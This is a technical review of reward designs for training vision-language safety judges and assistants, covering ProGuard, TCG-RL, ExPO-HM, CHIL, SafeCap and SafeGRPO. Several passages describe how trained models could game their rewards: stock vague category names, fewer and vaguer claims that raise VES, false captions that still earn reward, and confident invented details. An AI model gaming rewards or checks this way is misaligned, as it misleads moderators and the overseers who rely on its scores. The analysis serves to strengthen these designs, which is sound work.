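If an image's true category is on the list, four answers might all call the image unsafe, with one giving the correct category number, two giving a wrong number and one inventing a category name. A reward that checked only the verdict would score all four the same. ProGuard's reward gives them 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The judge therefore learns about categories even from an image whose verdict it already gets right.

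This scheme gives no credit for choosing a category close to the right one. If the list has two levels and the image shows illegal drugs, choosing "Weapons", which is in the same top-level category as drugs, earns no more than choosing "Copyright". A developer could give part of the second 0.5 for choosing the right top-level category.

The scheme also favors listed categories when the judge is unsure. Suppose only one listed category is plausible for an image, and let $u$ be the probability that the true category is missing from the list. Choosing the plausible category earns $1-u$ on average from the category term. Inventing a name earns $0.5u$ on average, plus the value of the name when the true category is missing. If names are worth about 0.1, inventing one earns more only when $u$ is above 0.625. As names improve, this threshold falls toward 0.5.

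### Scoring a new name

A new name will seldom match the official one word for word, so Yu and colleagues compare meanings. They wrote several synonyms for each category. For "Animal Abuse" these include "Cruelty to Animals" and "Inhumane Treatment of Animals". An embedding model, which turns a phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists, then measures how similar the judge's name is to each synonym. If $s_{\max}$ is the highest of these similarities and $s_{\text{mean}}$ is their average, the reward for the name is

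$$r_{\text{name}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\max}-0.7}{0.6},\ \frac{s_{\text{mean}}-0.6}{0.8},\ 0\right).$$

For a name with a maximum similarity of 0.85 and a mean of 0.70, the first term is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 and the second is 0.10/0.8 = 0.125. The reward is the larger of the two, 0.25, which is half the reward for a perfect name.

The formula printed in the ProGuard paper uses the maximum similarity in both terms, which is probably a misprint. The accompanying text describes a maximum and a mean, each with its own threshold. If both terms used the maximum, the second would never be smaller than the first, so the first would serve no purpose. Under the printed formula, the example would earn 0.3125.

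If the second term is read as using the mean, it rewards names that are roughly right. A name with a maximum of 0.70 and a mean of 0.66 gets nothing from the first term but 0.075 from the second. Yu and colleagues want the judge to find the right general area first and a precise name later.

However, phrase similarity is a loose standard. Several of the synonyms are vague, such as "Harmful Behaviors in Reality" and "Shocking or Disturbing Content". A judge might learn a few stock phrases that are moderately similar to many categories, and the reward would then favour a general name over a specific one that gives a moderator more information.

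### How ProGuard did

Yu and colleagues compared ProGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that Google released in 2025, on their own category list and four lists from other groups. In the table, "category" is the accuracy of choosing the right category from a complete list. "Gap" is the F1 score for noticing that the right category is missing after the researchers removed half the categories. "Name" is the average reward for the proposed category name, rescaled so that a perfect name scores 100.

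| Category list | Category: ProGuard-7B | Gemini | Gap: ProGuard-7B | Gemini | Name: ProGuard-7B | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard (text) | 77.0 | 71.2 | 56.9 | 17.1 | 32.6 | 11.3 |
| ProGuard (text with image) | 70.0 | 47.2 | 60.3 | 30.4 | 26.9 | 4.4 |
| ProGuard (images) | 76.0 | 30.7 | 57.6 | 15.0 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 (text) | 49.0 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 20.3 | 15.8 |
| BeaverTails-V (text with image) | 58.5 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 43.2 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
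| OpenAI Moderation (text) | 76.6 | 88.4 | 67.9 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 36.5 |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 29.9 | 48.5 | 66.9 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 13.3 |

**Choosing from the list.** ProGuard beat Gemini on all three parts of ProGuard's own test but lost on all four outside category lists. The contrast is sharpest on images, where ProGuard's accuracy fell from 76.0% on its own categories to 29.9% on LlavaGuard's. The LlavaGuard scores are all multiples of 1/268, which suggests a test of 268 images. If so, Gemini classified about 50 more images correctly than ProGuard, too many to attribute to chance.

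The categories in ProGuard's own list overlap. A photograph of a stabbing could go under "Weapons", "Violent and Property Crime", "Killing Scenes" or "Horrific Content", and the right answer is whichever one the labelling models tended to choose. ProGuard could learn those choices from tens of thousands of examples, while Gemini had none. One of the labelling models was also a larger version of the model ProGuard started from. Gemini's 30.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises harm.

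LlavaGuard's list is hard for a different reason. Helff and colleagues attach a guideline to each category that says what is allowed and what is not, because without one a model might ban all nudity, including medical images. Yu and colleagues list only the category names in their appendix. If the test prompts also left out the guidelines, every model had to guess where "Sexual Content" ends and "Nudity Content" begins. That might explain why no model got even half of the images right, but not why ProGuard did worse than Gemini. The 3B version of ProGuard scored 35.5%, higher than the 7B version, so the larger judge may have fitted ProGuard's own categories too closely.

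Still, ProGuard did far better than the earlier judges in the comparison. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter judge from Meta, chose the right category for 7.1% of LlavaGuard's images and 4.9% of ProGuard's. Yu and colleagues acknowledge on the project's website that ProGuard trails closed commercial models at this task.

**Detecting unlisted harms.** ProGuard has a clear lead on every list in recognizing that a harm is unlisted. General models tend to force such a harm into one of the remaining categories, and ProGuard's training with missing categories evidently discouraged this. But if half the test cases are unlisted, as one would expect after removing half the categories, a judge that always answers "unlisted" gets an F1 of 66.7 (precision 0.5, recall 1). ProGuard-7B scored slightly above that on only two of the seven tests.

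ProGuard's reports of gaps could still be informative despite this score. A judge that noticed half of the gaps and was right in 70% of its reports would have an F1 of only 58. Without separate figures for precision and recall, we can't tell how often ProGuard reports a gap that doesn't exist. A platform would need to know this, because every false report sends someone to look for a new kind of harm in an ordinary case.

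Yu and colleagues report a 64.8% improvement in how well ProGuard describes unlisted risks. That figure matches its average lead over Gemini across the seven tests, 21.4 against 13.0. On the four outside lists, ProGuard averages 17.8 and Gemini 17.6, so almost all of the lead comes from categories ProGuard was trained on.

On the outside lists, ProGuard named harms better than Gemini for Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails-V, but worse for OpenAI Moderation and LlavaGuard. Yu and colleagues had drawn on Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails-V for their own category list. ProGuard therefore beat Gemini where the missing names were likely to resemble names it had already seen, as one would expect if it mostly reproduces those names.

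### Measuring names with the training reward

The naming test uses the same formula as the training reward, and ProGuard was the only model in the comparison trained on it. Any wording habit that raises the similarity score would also raise the test result, whether or not it makes a name clearer. Yu and colleagues wrote new synonyms for the outside lists, which prevents ProGuard from repeating memorised ones, but they kept the same embedding model and thresholds.

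GPT-4o mini's results suggest that the naming score depends heavily on wording. The model detected gaps in LlavaGuard's list fairly well, with an F1 of 57.1, but its names for the missing categories scored 0.7 out of 100. It very likely can describe self-harm or animal cruelty in four words. More likely, it used phrasing that the formula scored poorly, or it did not follow the output format.

Yu and colleagues checked the formula against human opinion. For each category, they took 30 pairs of names that the judge had produced during training and asked experts which name fitted better. The experts preferred the name with the higher score more than 80% of the time in every category.

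This supports the formula for large differences, but the test included only pairs that differed by more than 0.1, a fifth of the whole range. GRPO also acts on much smaller differences. If four answers all identify the gap and their names score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct verdict would get. No one has checked whether people would prefer that name. Adding close pairs to the human test would show the smallest difference that is still meaningful, and the reward could then treat anything smaller as a tie.

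### Learning categories by imitation

Judges can also learn categories without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained a judge with SFT on their SafeAtlas-VL dataset, then added a small component on top that learns to sort harm into 15 categories. The component is trained with the same kind of loss as SFT, applied to the probability it gives the labelled category. They also defined 55 subcategories, but used these to search for varied images, not as labels for the judge to predict.

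This loss has an advantage over ProGuard's reward when a category is unfamiliar, because it raises the probability of the right category even if the judge would never have chosen it. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the judge already gives. If the judge gives the right category 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 answers will not contain it. However, the loss only works for a fixed list of categories and cannot directly reward a sensible name that differs from the reference.

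On 3,900 test cases, the 8B judge chose the right category 76.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 had some advantage, since it helped label the images. But only 700 of the cases are images without text, and Wang and colleagues do not give a separate score for them. The test also uses the team's own categories and labels, and ProGuard's drop on LlavaGuard's list shows that such a score may be a poor predictor of accuracy on another list.

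The judge's mistakes cluster where categories overlap. It was correct about 88% of the time on risky financial practices but only 53% on "false beliefs". Its two most common errors were labeling unfair content as toxic and labeling fraud as a violation of personal property. A reward that requires an exact match would penalize these answers as severely as absurd ones. Before training on such categories, a developer could either merge the ones that annotators often confuse or accept either label.

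### Do finer labels improve the verdict?

Training a judge to identify which harm an image shows might also make it better at deciding whether the image is unsafe. Yu and colleagues do not report a version of ProGuard trained on verdicts alone, so their results don't show whether this happens. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ProGuard-7B beat GuardReasoner-VL-7B on both sets of images without text, by 69.6 to 62.4 and 70.2 to 67.1, but it had also trained on about twice as many such images.

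The two teams rank the models in opposite orders on requests that come with an image. On BeaverTails-V, Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 88.4 for ProGuard-7B and 80.5 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B, while Wang and colleagues report 78.0 for ProGuard-7B and 87.5 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B. The teams may have used different prompts or definitions of F1. Whatever the reason, an eight-point lead in one team's tests is weak evidence for a reward design when another team finds the opposite.

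Wang and colleagues compare coarse and fine labels directly, though for levels of risk and not for categories. Judges trained with SFT on two levels averaged an F1 of about 68 across 11 tests, and judges trained on all five levels averaged about 78. But the two-level judges trained only on the clearest safe and unsafe examples, while the five-level judges also saw the disputed cases in between, which are probably the most useful for learning where the boundary lies. Training two-level judges on the disputed cases too, each labeled safe or unsafe, would show how much of the gain comes from the finer labels.

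For requests and responses, the five levels are based on agreement among three existing judges rather than on severity. Wang and colleagues put unanimous verdicts at the two ends and disagreements in the middle. Among their calibration requests, drawn from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, the share labeled "unsafe" rises from 2.7% at the lowest level to 96.5% at the highest. But a mild insult that all three judges flag ranks above a bomb recipe that one of them misses. A reward based on these levels could give partial credit for a verdict one level away, but it would train the judge to predict how disputed a case is, not how much harm the content could do.

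## Rewarding explanations that match the image

A harm category shows a moderator what kind of problem the judge found, but not what in the picture led to the verdict. The explanation should provide that information, but it can be wrong even when the verdict and category are right.

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of COVID-19 memes. The meme shows a political figure and a spray bottle, with the words "Is this a vaccine?" and a caption joking that people who kill themselves cannot die of COVID. A judge built with Thyme, a method that lets a model crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasons, correctly called the meme harmful. But it mistook the spray bottle for hand sanitizer and said the meme was harmful because it presents hand sanitizer as a vaccine. The harm is actually in the caption, but a label-match reward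 would still give this answer the full reward because its label is correct.

An explanation has to be grounded, with factual claims that are visible in the image, and its attribution has to be right, so that it names the actual harm or target. The verdict also has to depend on the explanation, so that a different explanation could have led to a different verdict. The Thyme explanation fails on grounding and attribution, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it influenced the verdict.

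### Checking an explanation fact by fact

Wang and colleagues measure grounding with a visual evidence score (VES), which they adapt from an existing method for finding false statements in image descriptions. A language model sorts the sentences of an explanation into description and analysis, sets the analysis aside, and splits the description into single claims called atomic facts, such as "the man holds a bottle". A vision-language model then looks at the image and answers yes or no for each fact. The score is the share of facts that pass:

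$$\text{VES} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I),$$

where $s(e_i, I)$ is 1 if the image $I$ supports fact $e_i$ and 0 if it does not. The Thyme explanation scored 0.867, which fits 13 supported facts out of 15. So an explanation can get the central object wrong and still have a fairly high VES.

This test is stricter than a test of truth because the image must show what the explanation claims. In one example, a model explaining a still from the sitcom *Red Dwarf* wrote that Chris Barrie plays the character Rimmer. That is true, but the image has no cast list, so the claim counts as a hallucination. This strictness matters for memes because a judge often has to recognise a politician or a film to understand the joke. The verifying model can also be wrong. In another example, the meme's text was too blurred for the researchers to read word for word, and they kept the verifier's answer.

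### Scoring the attribution

The safety attribution score (SAS) is 1 minus the average rate of three interpretation errors in explanations: inventing a harm in a harmless meme, excusing a harm in a harmful one, and naming the wrong target or type of harm when the "harmful" verdict is correct. For example, an untrained Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters had error rates of 10.4%, 1.3% and 14.3% on the COVID-19 memes, which gives an SAS of 91.3%.

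The grader is a language model that reads only the explanation. It is instructed to assume that every stated visual fact is true, so that perception errors aren't counted twice. The instructions are also lenient, counting an invented harm only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful reading, and an excused harm only if the explanation describes something clearly harmful and then dismisses it. A judge that never notices a slur therefore commits neither error. Wang and colleagues conclude that models invent harm more often than they overlook it, but defining overlooked harm this narrowly made that result likely.

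SAS has two more problems as a way of comparing judges. First, it covers only explanations without visual errors, so each judge is scored on a different set of memes, and a judge that makes many visual errors may have few left to score. Second, in PrideMM, a set of memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, the reference annotation is the meme's stance, but the printed prompt asks the grader whom the meme targets. The same Qwen3-VL model got the attribution wrong for 45% of the PrideMM memes it had correctly flagged, and some of those errors may come from this mismatch.

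### More accurate verdicts, equally unreliable explanations

The tests use four meme datasets: Harm-C (3,544 memes about COVID-19), Harm-P (3,552 about US politics), MAMI (11,000, for detecting misogyny) and PrideMM (5,063). When an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B explained its verdicts, its VES ranged from 73.3 on Harm-C to 81.4 on MAMI, so the images did not support roughly a fifth to a quarter of its visual claims. The 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on all four datasets.

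Models made fewer errors about which people and objects were present than about attributes, such as colours and numbers, and relations, such as who is holding what. For one meme, a model copied a subtitle correctly but attributed the line to a cartoon character who isn't in the picture. Safety verdicts often depend on relations, such as whether a man in a kitchen is pointing a knife at someone.

Models seldom take a closer look at an image, though one might expect it to help. With DyFo, a method that offers cropping and similar tools, the 7B model used a tool on 21% to 28% of the memes in three of the datasets. It chose a crop that covered less than 85% of the image on only 12% to 15% of the memes.

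Reinforcement learning on verdicts did not fix the explanations either. Ordinary GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy on Harm-C from 66.4% to 74.0%, while VES fell from 73.3 to 71.2. VES also fell on the other three datasets, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. These drops are small enough to be noise. It matters more that grounding did not improve while accuracy rose by almost 7 points on average, as one would expect from a reward that does not depend on the facts in the explanation.

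### TCG-RL

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is Tool-Contrastive Grounding Reinforcement Learning (TCG-RL). It trains a judge with GRPO on groups of eight answers, and the judge can crop, resize and rotate the image as it reasons. The reward has four parts:

$$R = \lambda_1 r_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda_3 F + R_{\text{tool}}.$$

$F$ is the explanation's grounding score, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The last part is a bonus or penalty meant to encourage the judge to use tools only where they help. Before training, the model writes an explanation of every training meme without tools, and the researchers store each explanation's VES. During training, a new explanation gets a fixed bonus if its VES is above the stored score for that meme by more than a small margin, and an equal penalty if it is below by more than that margin. For example, if the stored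 score is 0.70 and the margin is 0.05, an explanation that scores 0.90 gets the bonus, 0.72 gets neither, and 0.60 gets the penalty.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The means are simple averages over the four datasets.

| | Harm-C accuracy | Harm-C VES | Mean accuracy | Mean VES | Mean SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.4 | 73.3 | 63.7 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
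| Thyme | 78.9 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| TCG-RL without the tool bonus | 74.8 | 81.9 | 72.3 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| TCG-RL | 78.0 | 94.5 | 74.4 | 96.3 | 81.0 |

Thyme is the closest comparison because TCG-RL uses its code and image tools. Thyme's reward already includes a term for consistent reasoning, but that term did not improve grounding. TCG-RL matches Thyme's accuracy and raises mean VES by 20 points, though about half of that gain disappears without the tool bonus.

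It is less clear that the comparison with tool-free explanations produced that half. As printed, the formula for the bonus does not check whether the judge used a tool, so an explanation written without cropping earns the bonus if its VES is high enough. Since all the answers in a GRPO group concern the same meme, they are compared with the same stored score. Within a group, the bonus therefore acts as a step in the grounding reward. With a weight of 1 on grounding and a bonus of 0.5 (values invented for illustration), the rewards for explanations scoring 0.64 and 0.76 differ by 0.12 without the bonus and by 1.12 with it.

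Removing the bonus therefore removes much of the incentive to ground explanations in the image, regardless of how much the tools contribute. Two more runs would separate these effects. One would drop the bonus and give $F$ a larger weight, and the other would keep the bonus but remove the tools.

### How much a VES of 94.5 is worth

TCG-RL is the only method in the table whose reward includes VES, so a high VES shows that the training worked as designed. How much else it shows depends on how independent the test is from the training. According to the appendix, both use the same procedure, which splits explanations into atomic facts and checks each one. In the test, Qwen3-32B splits the explanations and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct checks the facts, but Wang and colleagues don't name the models used in training. If they were the same, any false claim that the verifier tends to accept would have raised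 both the reward and the test score. Having people or an unrelated model check a few hundred explanations would show how much of the gain is real.

The other weakness is that VES is a ratio. An explanation that makes two trivial but true claims scores 1.0, while one that makes ten specific claims and gets nine right scores 0.9, even though it is far more useful to a moderator. A judge can therefore raise its reward by making fewer and vaguer claims.

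The published examples show signs of this. One Harm-C meme shows a man with a bottle of bleach and calls it medicine that kills the virus. Thyme mistook the bleach for cough drops and classified the meme as harmless. TCG-RL classified it correctly and quoted both captions in its explanation, but it called the bleach only "a product" and said the meme may trivialise a health issue or spread misinformation. The explanation is accurate, but a moderator who read it would not learn that the supposed medicine is bleach, which is what makes the meme dangerous.

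The meme about suicide is similar. TCG-RL's explanation scored a perfect 1.0, but after quoting the caption, it describes the harm as insensitivity toward people affected by COVID-19 and never identifies the joke about suicide as the problem.

Two examples can't establish how common this is. Wang and colleagues describe TCG-RL's explanations as more concise, which could mean that the judge dropped padding or substance. Comparing the average number of atomic facts per explanation before and after training would help show which.

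A reward could also measure coverage. Annotators would list the facts that a sound explanation of each meme has to mention, and the reward would be the harmonic mean of VES and the share of those facts that the explanation covers, as F1 combines precision and recall. For the bleach meme, the facts might be that the bottle contains bleach and that the caption calls it medicine. An explanation that makes no false claims but covers only the second fact would score 0.67. One that covers both facts and gets nine of its ten claims right would score 0.95. The drawback is that annotators would have to write a list for each meme, which VES does not require.

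### Explanation rewards that never check the picture

Three other projects also reward explanations, but none of their explanation rewards uses a grader that looks at the image. *ExPO-HM* trains judges of hateful memes. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) trains judges with Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning (CHIL). *SafeCap* trains an assistant.

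| Method | Trains | What earns the explanation reward | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCG-RL | judges | visual claims that the image supports | sees the image |
| ExPO-HM | judges | a certain and correct verdict after the explanation | none |
| CHIL | judges | linking picture and text, and supporting the verdict | reads text only |
| SafeCap | an assistant | a detailed caption from which a text-only model makes the same safety decision | reads text only |

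**ExPO-HM.** The idea behind this reward is that a good explanation should leave little doubt about the verdict. Once the judge has written its explanation, the training program takes the probabilities it gives to the possible verdicts and computes their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_d p(d)\log p(d),$$

which is zero when the judge is certain and highest when it is undecided. The reward then depends on both the entropy and whether the verdict is right. For a yes-or-no verdict and the default settings, the extreme cases are these:

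| | At least 98% certain | At most 80% certain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | +0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.05 | +0.20 |

Between these extremes, the value changes gradually. The judge also earns 1 point for a correct verdict, so an uncertain wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one. The term is useful when the verdicts in a group are all right or all wrong, because the answers still differ in certainty, which gives GRPO a training signal.

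On the Hateful Memes benchmark, adding the entropy term to otherwise identical training raised macro-F1 from 78.4 to 81.1. A language model also graded how well the explanations agreed with human-written ones, and the score rose from 5.8 to 6.2 out of 10. Ordinary GRPO scored 74.5 and 5.2 on these measures, so the other changes to the training contributed more than the entropy term. People rated the explanations' helpfulness from 0 to 4, giving an average of 1.6 to GRPO's and 2.2 to the full method's.

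One of those other changes trains attribution by having the judge name the type of attack or the group under attack during the first half of reinforcement learning, and checking its answer against labels. This change, the entropy term, and SFT that spelled out the moderation rules for these categories together raised the F1 score for naming the target from 64.5 under ordinary GRPO to 77.2. A developer who has such labels can therefore train attribution with a simple rule, without a model to grade the explanation.

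The entropy reward does not ensure grounding, because it does not depend on whether the explanation is true. If a judge invents a swastika in a meme that is hateful for some other reason, it will reach the right verdict with great certainty and receive the full bonus. *ExPO-HM* reports that lower entropy correlated with better explanation scores across 60 results (−0.78). But those results compare whole systems, and better training could have improved both numbers independently. The correlation therefore does not show that when the same judge writes two explanations, the one that leaves it more certain is better.

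The reward was also designed to make the judge unsure when it is wrong, but it failed to do so. After training, wrong verdicts had an average entropy of 0.048, which corresponds to about 99% certainty, compared with 0.226, or about 94%, under ordinary GRPO. *ExPO-HM* points out that correct verdicts had even lower entropy, and that the 3-billion-parameter judge's Brier score, which measures the error in its stated probabilities, improved from 0.590 to 0.283. But that score also improves when a judge is right more often, as this one was. A platform that set a strict threshold would still face many confident mistakes, the same problem Chegini and colleagues found in text judges that reason.

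**CHIL.** Saha and colleagues study memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone. In one example, the picture shows banknotes coming out of a machine and the text reads "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting. Their benchmark, MuPHI, has 659 harmful memes of this kind and 971 harmless ones. It includes pairs that share the same generated picture and differ only in the text laid over it.

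Untrained models described the pictures and text well enough in at least 87.5% of their explanations, but explained why the combination was harmful in only 52% to 76%. So explaining the harm (attribution) is a bigger problem than describing the content (grounding), at least for this kind of meme. The grounding figure looks much better than the VES results, probably because a mostly correct description passes and the generated pictures are simpler than real memes.

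CHIL therefore rewards explanations that connect the picture and the text. After SFT on the labels, it trains the judge using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a score for the explanation. A frozen language model scores the explanation from 0 to 3 on several scales, including whether it derives its meaning from picture and text together. If the verdict is wrong, the judge receives only a fraction of this score, so a fluent argument for the wrong answer adds little to the reward.

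The grader receives the meme's text, the explanation and the verdict, but not the picture. A judge could therefore earn points by describing a picture that fits the text, even if the actual picture is different. The explanation score does not discourage this, and the verdict reward does so only when the invented description leads to a wrong verdict.

Judges trained with CHIL usually handled unfamiliar memes better than those trained with label-only SFT. Saha and colleagues trained three models on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. With MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P as the training data, CHIL beat label-only SFT in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points of macro-F1. With Hateful Memes, CHIL gained 8.9 points on memes from the same source but did worse in 7 of 9 tests on other datasets. They suspect that the inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes are the cause. This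 is plausible, because a judge that learns to argue for inconsistent labels learns little that applies to other datasets.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the explanation reward, because the SFT judges learned to output only a label, while the CHIL judges also got reinforcement learning and wrote out their reasoning. Compared with a fairer baseline, GRPO with a reward for the verdict only, CHIL modestly improved the explanations on all three models. Saha and colleagues credit the verdict reward with much of the gain in classification. They graded the explanations against human-corrected ones, using a different model from the one used in training, so this measure is more independent than TCG-RL's VES.

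**SafeCap.** The assistant captions the image before it answers the user, and the caption's reward is

$$R_{\text{caption}} = g \times u,$$

where $g$ is 1 if the assistant and the frozen text-only model, which sees the caption but not the image, make the same safety decision, and 0 if they do not. $u$ is a grader's score for how much the caption describes. A caption that leaves out a weapon can thus cost the assistant its reward, if the assistant refuses because of the weapon and the text-only model, knowing nothing of it, goes ahead and helps.

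But the test cannot detect a false caption. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a hair dryer and asks how to clean the object in it. The assistant describes a gun and refuses. Given that caption, the text-only model also refuses. The two agree and the caption is detailed, so the false caption earns a high reward. *SafeCap* acknowledges that its grader is not given the image and measures coverage, not correctness.

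The results suggest that false captions did not become dominant. Removing the caption reward lowered average safety by 2.5 points and average performance on six vision tests by 2.4, and an assistant that had learned to invent details would be unlikely to do better on vision tests. Yet the captions do not fully account for the assistant's safety. In the run with the largest improvement, average safety rose from 40.4 to 59.4 when the assistant answered after captioning, but safety fell when a text-only model answered from that assistant's captions alone.

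*SafeCap* computes a separate advantage for each part of the reward and then adds them up, which keeps a part with large variation from dominating the others. Without this step, safety fell by 2.0 points. The step would also be useful for training a judge that is rewarded for its verdict, grounding and attribution at once, because the same problem arises there.

The caption test could also be used to train a judge, but the text-only model's verdict should match the label rather than the judge's own verdict. Otherwise, two matching but wrong verdicts would pass. Even with this change, a false caption that happened to lead to the right label would pass, so the reward would still need to check the caption against the image.

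### Whether the explanation produced the verdict

An accurate explanation may have played no part in the verdict. It can only have influenced the verdict if the judge wrote it first. The best sign that reasoning influences verdicts comes from Chegini and colleagues, who saw the probability of "unsafe" rise as text judges reasoned their way into false alarms. This shows that the written reasoning had an effect, but not which statements mattered.

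*ExPO-HM* reports a human evaluation in which the verdict followed from the explanation in 96% of cases for ordinary GRPO and 100% for the full method. These results don't show that the explanation led to the verdict, because a judge that chose its verdict first and then wrote an explanation to fit it would score equally well.

The share of visual claims that the image did not support was about 24% with Thyme and 4% with TCG-RL, while mean accuracy stayed at about 74%. If many verdicts had depended on the false claims, removing them should have changed accuracy noticeably. Most of them were probably incidental details, so correcting or omitting them did not change the real grounds for the verdicts. This evidence is indirect, however, and the training may also have fixed some verdicts and spoiled others.

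Saha and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing the meme. They pair harmful memes with versions made harmless by new text or a new picture, then measure how often the judge's verdict changes and how often both verdicts are right. On MuPHI, where only the text changes, a Qwen2.5-VL judge changed its verdict in 21.5% of pairs after SFT and 25.4% after CHIL. The best of the three models reached 59.7%. A judge that calls both versions harmful is probably basing its verdicts on the picture they share, regardless of how its explanation describes the text.

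On pairs from the Hateful Memes data, where the picture changes, CHIL made the Qwen2.5-VL judge more responsive to the picture but not much better at interpreting it. The share of pairs on which the verdict changed rose from 18.5% to 30.9%, but the share with both verdicts right rose only from 16.3% to 20.6%. The share that changed in the wrong direction rose from 2.2% to 10.3%.

These pairs test whether the verdict depends on the meme's content. To test whether it depends on the explanation, a researcher could edit the explanation, for instance by replacing "gun" with "umbrella", and have the judge continue from the edited text to a verdict. If the verdict stays "unsafe", either the gun did not decide it or the judge relied on the image rather than the edited text. Repeating the test with the gun also removed from the image would help distinguish these two possibilities.

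Neither edit requires human-written explanations, so a developer could run both on an existing judge. Turning them into a reward would be harder. If a judge opened every explanation with "this image is unsafe", its verdicts would depend heavily on its explanations but not on the facts, so the reward would have to count only changes that result from editing a fact.

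## Rewarding refusal only where it is warranted

A judge's verdict describes content, so it does not determine whether an assistant should refuse a user's request. A historian might upload a hateful propaganda poster and ask when it was printed. A judge can correctly call the poster unsafe, but an assistant has no reason to refuse the question. In other cases, the assistant should refuse even though a judge would rate both the image and the text as safe if it examined each alone.

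A reward for refusing therefore has to depend on what the user wants and what an answer would contain, as well as on the image. Most studies that have tried this train assistants rather than judges, though some of these assistants write a safety verdict before they respond. Only the results about that verdict apply to judges.

### Images and text that change each other's meaning

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, give the example of a photograph of bleach and a toilet cleaner that contains hydrochloric acid. The user asks for help cleaning the bathroom according to instructions that use both. The photograph and the request are each harmless, but mixing the products releases chlorine gas. The SIUO benchmark consists of cases like this. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these cases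 from those where the image, the text or both are unsafe on their own.

The opposite problem arises when the image is alarming but the request is legitimate. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models only to describe pictures of written instructions, some of them harmful, such as a question about making a bomb. The ideal response, called safe completion, describes the picture and warns about the harmful text without passing it on. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this for 12.9% of the harmful pictures. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time, while GPT-5 answered directly 97% of the time. The safe-completion standard is strict, since the user can already read the text that the assistant is supposed to leave out.

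DUAL-Bench also shows that a refusal measure can count good responses as refusals. It classifies every response as either a direct answer or a refusal, and the human reference responses score 100% on both refusal and safe completion. A helpful description with a warning therefore counts as a refusal. Penalizing this refusal rate in training would discourage the responses that score highest on safe completion.

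Sometimes the right decision depends on both the image and the request. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if it shows spoiled food, but asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, audited five public benchmarks meant to test such situations and found that in each one, the image alone offered a shortcut to the label. In MSSBench, for instance, each of the 578 images appears with several requests, but its label is always the same.

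Removing that shortcut can introduce another, which is to judge by the request alone. Zhang and colleagues paired harmless and harmful requests from MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look risky, with identical photographs. A simple classifier given a grey canvas instead of the photograph still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 96% of the time. They then built groups that combine two scenes with two requests, where only one of the four combinations is unsafe. A rule that uses only the scene or only the request can rank the unsafe combination first in at most half of these groups. Training data with the same structure would stop a reward from favouring either shortcut.

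### SafeGRPO

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to write a description of the image and three safety verdicts before it responds. The first verdict is on the image, the second on the text, and the third on the two combined. If the combination is unsafe, the assistant should refuse and briefly explain why. Otherwise it should answer normally.

The training set has about 3,000 images paired with requests, mostly from two existing safety datasets. GPT-5 scored the safety of each image, its text and the two combined from 0 to 10, and gave its confidence in each score. Rong and colleagues treated scores of 0 to 3 as unsafe and 7 to 10 as safe, and discarded examples with any score in between or any confidence below 7. Volunteers checked a sample of the labels and largely agreed with them, though Rong and colleagues give no figure. Every reward depends on GPT-5's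 labels, although they call the method self-rewarding. The filter also removes borderline cases, where an assistant most needs to learn when to refuse.

The reward is

$$R = I_{\text{format}} \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}).$$

$R_{\text{tag}}$ is zero if the verdict on the combination is wrong. If it is right, the assistant earns 0.5, plus 0.25 for each correct verdict on the image and the text. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the assistant reaches the right verdict on the combination and also refuses or answers as it should, and 0 otherwise. For a correctly formatted response, the possible totals are:

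| Verdict on the combination | Verdicts on image and text | Refuses or answers correctly | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both right | yes | 1 |
| Right | one right | yes | 0.875 |
| Right | both wrong | yes | 0.75 |
| Right | both right | no | 0.5 |
| Right | one right | no | 0.375 |
| Right | both wrong | no | 0.25 |
| Wrong | any | either | 0 |

This reward ties the action to the verdict. Oddly, an assistant that correctly calls a request unsafe and then helps anyway can earn 0.5, while one that calls the same request safe but refuses earns nothing, even though refusing does less harm.

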